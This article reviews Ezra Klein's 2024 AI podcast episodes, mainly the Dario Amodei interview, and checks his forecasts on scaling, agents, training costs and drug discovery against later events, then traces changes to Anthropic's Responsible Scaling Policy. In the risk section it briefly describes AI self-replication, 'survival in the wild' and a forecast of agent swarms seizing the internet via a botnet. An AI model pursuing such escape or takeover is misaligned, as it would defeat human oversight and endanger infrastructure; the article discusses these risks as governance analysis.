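# The Ezra Klein Show on AI in 2024: Dario Amodei and Scaling

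## The 2024 episodes and what scaling laws say

Ezra Klein is an American political journalist who hosts The New York Times' *The Ezra Klein Show*, an interview podcast mostly about politics. In April and May 2024, five episodes were wholly or partly about artificial intelligence. The main one, published on 12 April, is a 90-minute interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei previously led the work on the language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) at OpenAI. He left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI.

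| Date (2024) | Guest | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Ethan Mollick, Wharton School | How should a person use AI at work now? |
| 5 April | Nilay Patel, editor in chief of The Verge | Will machine-made content break the internet or clear the way for something better? |
| 12 April | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | What follows if AI keeps improving with scale? |
| 21 May | James Pethokoukis, American Enterprise Institute | Why did American innovation slow after the 1960s, and what should government do about technologies such as AI? |
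| 24 May | Holly Herndon, musician and artist | How can artists experiment with AI without taking other people's work to train it? |

Klein treated the April episodes as a set, referring to "our recent series on artificial intelligence" when he introduced a conversation with the magazine editor Adam Moss on 23 April. The show came close to the subject two other times, in episodes not listed in the table. On 9 January, in an episode that The New York Times titled "How to Discover Your Own Taste", Kyle Chayka discussed how recommendation algorithms affect culture. On 6 September the feed carried a segment from another Times podcast in which the novelist Curtis Sittenfeld competed with ChatGPT to write a short story. From October to December, when the presidential election took up most of the show, no episode title or summary from The New York Times was about AI.

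The series began with The New York Times' *How Should I Be Using A.I. Right Now?*, the Mollick episode. In the episode notes, Klein admitted that he could see a powerful technology arriving but could not work out how to use it in his own job. Three days later, The New York Times' *Will A.I. Break the Internet?* covered the spam that the same technology was already adding to the web. In the Amodei episode, the question was where the technology was heading, and his answer depends on scaling laws.

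### How error falls with compute

Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its size, training data and compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Klein told listeners that these are observations, not laws, and that the relationship is exponential. In the episode notes to The New York Times' *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, he wrote that Amodei and his colleagues fed a model more and more data and found that it got better "exponentially", along a curve that rose slowly and then shot up "like a hockey stick". Klein was right that scaling laws are observations, but "exponential" is inaccurate, because the curve that Amodei's team published has almost the reverse shape.

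Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To measure the model's error, called the *loss*, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and average this over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a 1 in 20 chance would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0. At 1 in 10 the loss would be about 2.3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

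Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this loss changed over a great many training runs at OpenAI. Amodei was one of the ten authors and guided the project throughout. The team trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Changing a model's proportions while holding its size fixed made very little difference, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. Scale made a large one. For compute, the fit was

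$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant that depends on details such as how one cuts the text into tokens. The formula assumes a model of the best size for the budget and enough data to train it on. Model size and data had power laws of their own, with exponents of 0.076 and 0.095.

The constant cancels when one compares two training runs, so the exponent does all the work. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, which is 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Doubling the compute cuts it by a little over 3%. To halve the loss a developer would need 2<sup>20</sup> times the compute, roughly a million times as much. For an imaginary model that starts from a loss of 3.0, the law gives these figures:

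| Compute | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10× | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 100× | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 8.4 |
| 1,000,000× | 1.50 | 4.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the remaining loss. The absolute reductions therefore shrink, from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, even though each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before. Economists would call this diminishing returns, and so does *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers the same exponents and notes that each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

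Steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. If a company multiplies its training compute by ten every two years, its loss falls by a predictable 11% in each two-year period, for as long as the company can sustain that growth. The exponential growth in inputs is also why the costs Amodei forecasts rise so fast.

The episode notes also mention only data, but more data was never enough by itself. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminished if either the model or the dataset stayed fixed while the other grew. Each time they made a model eight times larger, they needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty. Amodei gave a fuller account later in 2024 in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, where he said that network size, training time and data have to increase together, and compared them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction.

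Amodei and Klein hardly differ on whether scaling laws are laws at all. Amodei told Fridman that there is "nothing but inductive inference" behind the belief that the next two years will resemble the last ten, and that nobody has yet explained in theory why scaling works. He believed in it because he had seen the trend continue despite so many doubts. That is reasonable evidence, though of a weaker kind than physicists have for a law of motion. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, which covered eight orders of magnitude in compute, but they still wrote that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

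### From lower error to greater ability

Klein might fairly reply that he was talking about what AI can do and that few listeners care about loss. An 11% cut in loss sounds small, but its importance may depend a great deal on which predictions improve. Much of any text is easy to predict from grammar and common phrases, and a model learns that part early. The rest is harder, such as the next line of a proof or the name of the murderer in the last chapter. A small further drop in loss could therefore go with a large change in usefulness. The 2020 paper measured loss, on the training distribution and on other kinds of text, but it did not measure usefulness, so "the model can do a programmer's job" is an additional claim.

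The claim is also hard to quantify. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI ability. Benchmark scores are related to ability but can stretch or compress differences in it, so the same progress may look like a sharp rise on one test and a plateau on another. If Lewis is right, and the argument seems hard to refute, we can safely call growth in compute "exponential" but not growth in capability.

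The research group Epoch AI maintains one of the more careful measures of AI progress, an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, the month of Klein's interview. A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several curves to four metrics and tested how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Lewis's objection applies to these results as well, since a change of slope on an index need not reflect the same change in ability. Still, the agreement among several metrics makes it difficult to argue that progress slowed after 2024.

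The cause of the speed-up matters for how one reads Amodei's case. Epoch AI links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, and to the laboratories' growing use of reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. The 2020 law describes only the first stage. Jared Kaplan, who led that work with Sam McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same distinction in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage, and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

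*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives a rough idea of how much progress comes from outside the first stage. It covers reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, and estimates how fast their scores on Epoch's index rose when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same. The scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a good part of recent progress came from methods that the curve Amodei helped draw in 2020 leaves out. That would weaken the claim that one simple law explains the rise in ability, but not his expectation that ability would keep rising.

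### Smooth progress and sudden attention

Amodei said in the interview that the technology improves smoothly while the public reacts to it in sudden bursts, a distinction that holds despite most of these complications. His example was the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI had GPT-3 in 2020, and few people outside the field took much notice. At the end of 2022 the company released ChatGPT, which ran on a descendant of that model behind a simple chat window, and within weeks AI was on front pages and under discussion in parliaments. The loss curves had shown no comparably abrupt change between the two.

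If this is right, public excitement is a poor measure of progress. A quiet year does not mean that the technology has stalled, and a launch may cause a sensation more because of its packaging than because the underlying model is much better. Governments tend to act when voters are paying attention, so their response would also come in bursts, and often late.

Smooth progress can still speed up or slow down. Scaling laws relate loss to compute, not to time. How quickly a company moves down the curve depends on how quickly it adds compute, and better training methods can shift the curve itself. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines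 to these losses. From 2022 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, some seven times faster. These results cover only one company and one kind of text, but someone who correctly expected smooth progress and extended the 2022–2025 line would still have badly underestimated how fast the loss fell next.

Klein wanted the episode to address whether Amodei was right and what would follow if he was. The first question is more complicated than it seems, because loss might keep falling without producing the particular abilities Amodei expected, or those abilities might come from training methods that the original scaling law does not describe. An interviewer could not settle that in April 2024, and Klein did not claim to. He accepted that Amodei might be right and named the episode after the second question. He wrote in the notes that people who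 build AI kept placing what sounded to him like distant science fiction "on the horizon of about the next two years". He wanted to know how societies that struggle with change, and governments that react slowly to it, could prepare on that schedule.

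## Amodei's forecasts about agents, cost and new knowledge

Amodei gave enough dates and prices in the interview that we can check much of what he said, more than two and a half years later.

### Agents and the birthday party

In April 2024 chatbots mostly answered questions, and Amodei compared using one to consulting an oracle. He expected public attitudes to change when *agents* arrived, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. In the interview, which a blog reproduces as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, he said that models would begin booking cars and restaurants and operating people's computers in "three to 18 months".

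Klein offered two test cases. The first was Devin, a then-unreleased AI programmer meant to do the linked tasks of a junior software engineer. The second was planning his son's fifth birthday. Klein wanted to know when an AI could suggest some options, let him pick one, and then order the cake, reserve the room and send the invitations. Amodei thought that "not all that much" stood in the way. He recalled that in 2022 a text-only model could already give the correct website for a restaurant in San Francisco, though it couldn't visit the site. This suggested to him that the model could already work out roughly what to do and only had to learn how to act.

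The main thing missing, in his view, was reliability. Writing software or planning a party can take 20 or 30 steps, and unless a model gets something like 99.9% of steps right, a mistake somewhere becomes likely. He gave no other figures, but the effect is easy to work out. If a model does each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*:

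| Accuracy per step | 20 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 21% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

A model that improves from 95% to 99% accuracy per step might seem only slightly better in conversation, but it goes from failing most 30-step tasks to finishing most of them. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten lets the model take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. This is one way smooth technical progress could suddenly change what people can use a model for.

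Amodei expected a new generation of models every four to eight months and guessed that agents needed one to four more generations to work really well. He estimated that this would take 3 to 24 months, but multiplying his figures gives 4 to 32 months, with the upper end falling in December 2026.

The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the whole task, but a real agent can often notice and fix its mistakes. If a model gets 95% of steps right and then corrects four in five of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99% per step, which raises its chance of finishing 30 steps from 21% to 74%.

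Klein's objection amounts to saying that errors are much easier to catch in some jobs than in others, though he did not put it that way. A programmer can compile and run code to see whether it works. To plan the party well, an agent would need to know a great deal about his son, the other children, which venues were good and how stressful each option would be for him. He doubted he could write all that down. He also did not trust chatbots to find it out, because he had learned to expect a bad answer from ChatGPT when it started searching the web.

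Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance "substantially faster". He replied in part that companies already train models on human opinion by paying people to rate responses, which is slow and expensive but works. He then accepted Klein's distinction as a good guide to what would happen in one to two years and what would take three to four. A few minutes earlier he had forecast 3 to 24 months for both cases, so his forecast for the party was now slower, and he did not reconcile the two.

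Amodei correctly forecast that models would soon act on computers. Anthropic released a model that could do so in autumn 2024, about half a year after the interview, and its coding agent, Claude Code, followed in 2025. Coding was also the first field to change, as both men expected. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Nilay Patel whom Klein interviewed), Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and that some engineers there wrote none. He considered this a weak measure, though, and put the overall speed-up at 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

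Dwarkesh Patel brought up a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that within Anthropic the gain was "really just unambiguous". His reply is weak evidence by itself, because the developers in the study also felt sure, and Anthropic sells the product.

Outside measurements support Amodei's forecast better. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, two years after Klein's interview. It was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. This is a great advance on 2024, but a 50% success rate is far below the reliability Amodei had in mind. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a 16-hour score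 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

The risk may well not be constant. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect METR's measure to rise faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage it over several months. If they are right, the simple formula becomes less accurate as agents improve.

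Progress on everyday computer tasks was slower. Twenty-two months into his 24-month window, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had climbed from about 15% to between 65% and 70%. He said computer use was still one of the things holding back deployment, because it had yet to "pass a point of reliability". Agents that could plausibly arrange a birthday party became widely available later in the year. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

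Those are the functions Klein asked for, but we can't tell from a product launch whether an agent will choose a venue that suits five-year-olds. Amodei seems to have been right about coding and about when agents would arrive, but too optimistic about errands if he meant the 24 months seriously. His other estimate, of three to four years, does not run out until 2028.

### The cost of one training run

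Developers mostly rent their chips by the hour, so the cost of training a model is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. In April 2024 Amodei estimated that the models then available cost about $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three. Models already in training, due later that year or early in 2025, were "closer in cost to $1 billion". He expected training costs to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

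Amodei had expected training costs near $1 billion in early 2025, but his own company reported a much lower figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released then. Anthropic later told Ethan Mollick, Klein's guest on 2 April 2024, that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, in a note that Willison (2025) reproduced. The company also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger.

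In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that peak, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $170 million at $2.50 an hour. The efficiency and the price are assumptions, but even if both are off by a factor of two, the cost would still be far below $5 billion.

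Kaplan's statement covers most models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold, and that Anthropic's next big run might use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which would cost around $2.6 billion at the same assumed price. Other companies keep their numbers secret and may be closer to Amodei's figures, since Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than they do. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel about a model that cost $1 billion and a successor that cost $10 billion, but he called those numbers stylised, so they cannot confirm the forecast.

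Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic was reportedly on course to double its spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. These totals cover experiments, failed runs and answering users' questions, as well as training the models that are released. Amodei's figure of $5 billion to $10 billion is too low for OpenAI's annual spending on compute, but looks too high for a single training run of most Claude models.

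Klein concluded from the forecast that if the price went from $1 billion to $10 billion and then perhaps $100 billion, only the largest companies, their partners and governments could build such models. Amodei basically agreed, though he expected plenty of work on small models to continue elsewhere. Cheaper training runs only partly weaken this argument, because a company must also pay for a great deal of research before it knows which run to do. In 2026 Amodei still expected three or perhaps four main players, as in cloud computing. But the barrier is not very high for developers willing to stay behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with publicly available weights, from the company Z.ai, trailed the closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months.

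### Algorithms, compute and the supply of chips

Because training methods improved, costs could stay below the forecast while ability kept rising. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish made a similar case on the same day. McCandlish added that progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

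*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss after the first stage of training. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Google gives more weight to compute in explaining its own recent progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's previous trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and organisational investment. Google was explaining one model's jump, while Kaplan was explaining several years of growth, so both could be right. The effects of compute and better algorithms are also hard to separate, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan himself calls compute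 "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

This may be why chips became scarce even though the final runs were cheaper than Amodei expected. He told Klein that Anthropic had enough compute for 2024 and probably for 2025, but that from 2026 demand would begin to strain the semiconductor industry. He predicted a "big supply crunch" in data centres, chips and energy within a few years. In May 2026 Epoch AI described supply as tight and said the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but demand has grown even faster, which pushed prices up. The rental price covers the building and the electricity as well as the chip, so it does not show which of them was scarcest.

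It is unclear how long this can continue. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the amount roughly triples each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion annually. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies can outgrow the rest of the industry for a few more years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute every year only if investment more than doubled annually from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

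### Can a model know more than its data?

Klein asked whether a model that reliably told truth from falsehood would need a new design. He had in mind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is limited to one subject and gives a confidence score for each prediction. Amodei doubted that anything "totally different" was necessary. He said a model can be better than the text it learned from, contrary to what many people assume, and gave addition as an example. Before its later stages of training, Claude 3 Opus could add 20-digit numbers with about 99.9% accuracy, although sums on the internet are less accurate.

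There are about 10<sup>40</sup> pairs of 20-digit numbers, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. It must have learned something close to the procedure. Amodei argued that one simple rule accounts for most of the sums in the data, whereas the mistakes follow no common pattern, so a model trained to predict text learns the rule more easily than it learns to be right 90% of the time and wrong the other 10%. He thought the same might be true of knowledge more widely, because true statements fit together and false ones tend not to.

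The example shows that a model can be more accurate than its data, but not that it can have a new idea, since people have known how to add for thousands of years and the rule was already in the data. A week earlier on the same show, Nilay Patel had criticized these systems as "statistical representations of the past" that he thought were weak at producing anything new.

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a much harder test of Patel's view than addition, and the result counts against it. In October OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is extremely hard to compute. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction. Nobody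 had written the proof before, so it was not in any training text.

Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, also reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 open mathematics problems. The model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on around 9% of them.

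Amodei's conclusion has held up better than his argument for it. It isn't obvious that a model finds a new construction by learning a simple rule from noisy examples, and developers now train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2024 he said reinforcement learning was probably good enough to train agents, so this training is hardly the "totally different" design he doubted was necessary, though it involves more than giving a larger model more text.

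Patel was talking mainly about culture, where the question remains open. A proof is correct whether or not anyone likes it, and a computer can often check it. No such check exists for a novel or a new style of music, whose value depends partly on what audiences have heard before and on whether other artists take it up. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that nobody can easily verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still "almost certain" that models would learn to do them, because he already saw skills carry over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. The argument about the birthday party depends on the same uncertainty about tasks that are hard to verify.

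### Drug discovery

Amodei spoke most enthusiastically about the benefits for medicine. He said models would at some point become better at drug discovery than the median human scientist, and biologists would notice their field moving three times as fast as before, and later ten times. He wanted the equivalent of a hundred AlphaFolds, and thought the way to get them was to make models smart enough to design the next AlphaFold.

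Klein, who had reported on health care for years, asked which part would go three times as fast. A candidate drug has to be tested in mice, then monkeys, then people, and AI does not supply more people willing to take an experimental drug. If a drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in human trials, and AI eliminated the other four, development would be only 1.7 times as fast. For it to be three times as fast, the trials would also have to shrink from six years to about 3.3.

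Amodei answered that AI might help with the trials too, by finding eligible patients, automating sign-up or simulating part of a trial so that it needs fewer people. He admitted he was no expert and some of this might not make sense. His pharmaceutical customers were starting with ordinary office work, and he said the larger changes were "maybe a small number of years off".

Dwarkesh Patel gave a better reply in the 2026 interview. Most trials fail because the drug does not work. If better science raised the success rate from, say, one candidate in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Klein's bottleneck limits how quickly any one drug reaches patients, but it is less of a limit on how many good drugs are produced.

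By then Amodei had moved some way towards Klein. He still described the great acceleration as yet to come, and expected trials to become much faster "but not infinitely fast". He said that after a drug is discovered, somebody has to manufacture it, get it approved and deliver it. Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio some 50 years after a vaccine became available. He worried that AI would find drugs faster than regulators could process them, and wanted a quicker approval process for drugs with clear benefits.

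### Scaling in 2026

Dwarkesh Patel also asked Amodei what was left of the scaling hypothesis now that so much progress came from reinforcement learning, for which no public scaling law existed. Amodei said his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It listed seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two things concerning numerical stability.

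He thought reinforcement learning fitted this picture because it supplied another such objective. Anthropic was seeing performance on a wide variety of tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, with diminishing returns like those of the first stage. He also expected breadth of training to matter, as it had in that stage. GPT-1, trained on a narrow set of texts, had generalised poorly, and GPT-2 did much better after training on a broad sample of the web. Developers had begun reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and were now adding many other tasks.

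Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, although he would not have predicted the specific direction of code. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch it would take only one to three.

The hypothesis also held that clever techniques do not matter very much, which is hard to reconcile with what Kaplan and McCandlish wrote about algorithms ten months later. Amodei could reply that better algorithms mostly get more out of each unit of compute, so they effectively enlarge the blob without adding operations. But his 2024 price forecasts assumed that better models would need far more chips running for far longer, which was not true of most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

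## Risk levels, pauses and private power

Klein thought a model with a reliable picture of the world might do a lot of good or a lot of harm, and he doubted that people would understand it deeply when it first appeared. He asked how a company could release one safely. Amodei pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic had published in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic matched its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and in 2024 it still promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind.

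### The levels and Amodei's dates

The steps on the scale are AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous viruses. In the interview transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei placed the models of April 2024 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 when it substantially increased the risk of biological or cyber misuse. For biology, the increase would be relative to what someone could do with a Google search. He expected to agree on a more exact test with former government biodefence staff, and tentatively suggested a threshold at which AI accounted for 20% of the total risk of biological attacks, or raised that risk by 20%.

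These tests differ slightly, because if AI accounts for 20% of the total risk, it has raised the risk by 25%. Biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a good baseline for either calculation, which is a bigger problem. The equivalent threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It does not include a percentage.

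Anthropic had not finished defining ASL-4. Amodei said it would cover models that let a state such as North Korea, China or Russia greatly increase its offensive military power, which is much harder than helping an amateur. It would also cover models close to being able to "replicate and survive in the wild", and probably some risks from persuasion. When Klein asked for dates, Amodei guessed that ASL-3 could easily come in 2024 or 2025, and ASL-4 anywhere from 2025 to 2028.

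Amodei was right about ASL-3, at least for the safeguards, which Anthropic activated in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. But it has never been clear that a model crossed the line he described. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company therefore added safeguards as a precaution. Some people do seem to be trying to misuse the models. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked multiple accounts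 whose activity could support bioweapons development.

The ASL-4 forecast is harder to judge because Anthropic dropped the category before reaching it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe safeguards that already exist. For future models, it prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. There was therefore no ASL-4 threshold when Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April.

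In substance, the forecast looks fairly good. In June Amodei called the evidence of AI's risks "undeniable" and gave Mythos Preview as the emblematic example, because of what its hacking ability could mean for banks, infrastructure and national security. That comes close to the military part of his description, though a risk to national security does not prove that any state has gained a large advantage. On survival in the wild, Amodei (2026) worried in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would fall in 2027, within his original range, but it is only a forecast.

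Anthropic now pays most attention to a threshold that Amodei did not mention to Klein, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A model meets it if the company sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, the threshold would be a year's progress equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence.

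By November, Anthropic had given two different answers in documents dated a day apart, both quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In one, the company judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, a filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

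### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times since it first published it:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
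| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite; Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; Anthropic states that it remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can request outside reviews |
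| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; full risk reports go to at least 200 staff instead of most staff |

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, also reads the old policy as a commitment to pause.

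Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic therefore published ambitious recommendations for the whole industry but said it could not commit to following them alone.

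Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to meet the threshold for AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level are well protected, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the case that worried Klein most. This is probably also the most likely case, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

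In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but he would rather it do so openly than silently break them later. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

### Learning without a disaster

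Amodei's argument for conditional pauses was as much about politics as about safety. He thought that a company worth trillions of dollars, or a general, would never give up a huge advantage because of a line on a graph, but might do so because of a demonstrated danger. If tests in 2025 showed that a model could help people create biological weapons, companies and officials who had dismissed a general warning might agree to hold back in a limited way across the industry until safeguards were ready, since most people do not want such technology in the world. Someone would still object that adversaries would get the capability anyway, but at least the trade-off would be clear.

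Once most companies followed policies like the RSP, legislators could turn those policies into law without worrying that they would kill the industry. People who doubted the dangers could accept the plan too, because companies could carry on if the tests found no danger. Amodei hoped that the world would "learn bloodlessly", from a convincing demonstration of the dangers in which nothing bad happened.

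Amodei did not expect this to gain much time. If a model reached a dangerous threshold and nobody understood how it worked inside, he thought a one-year stop in 2027 was "probably feasible". He thought a ten-year stop would be really hard, because other countries would build the models, people would break the law and the economic pressure would be immense.

Klein doubted that companies would ever stop. Anthropic had argued that people had to build powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Then every company started building them, and companies and countries ended up racing each other. Klein had found members of Congress thoughtful about AI, but also very concerned about international competition. He thought there was always a reason to keep going. Amodei agreed with all of this and said he had no easy answer.

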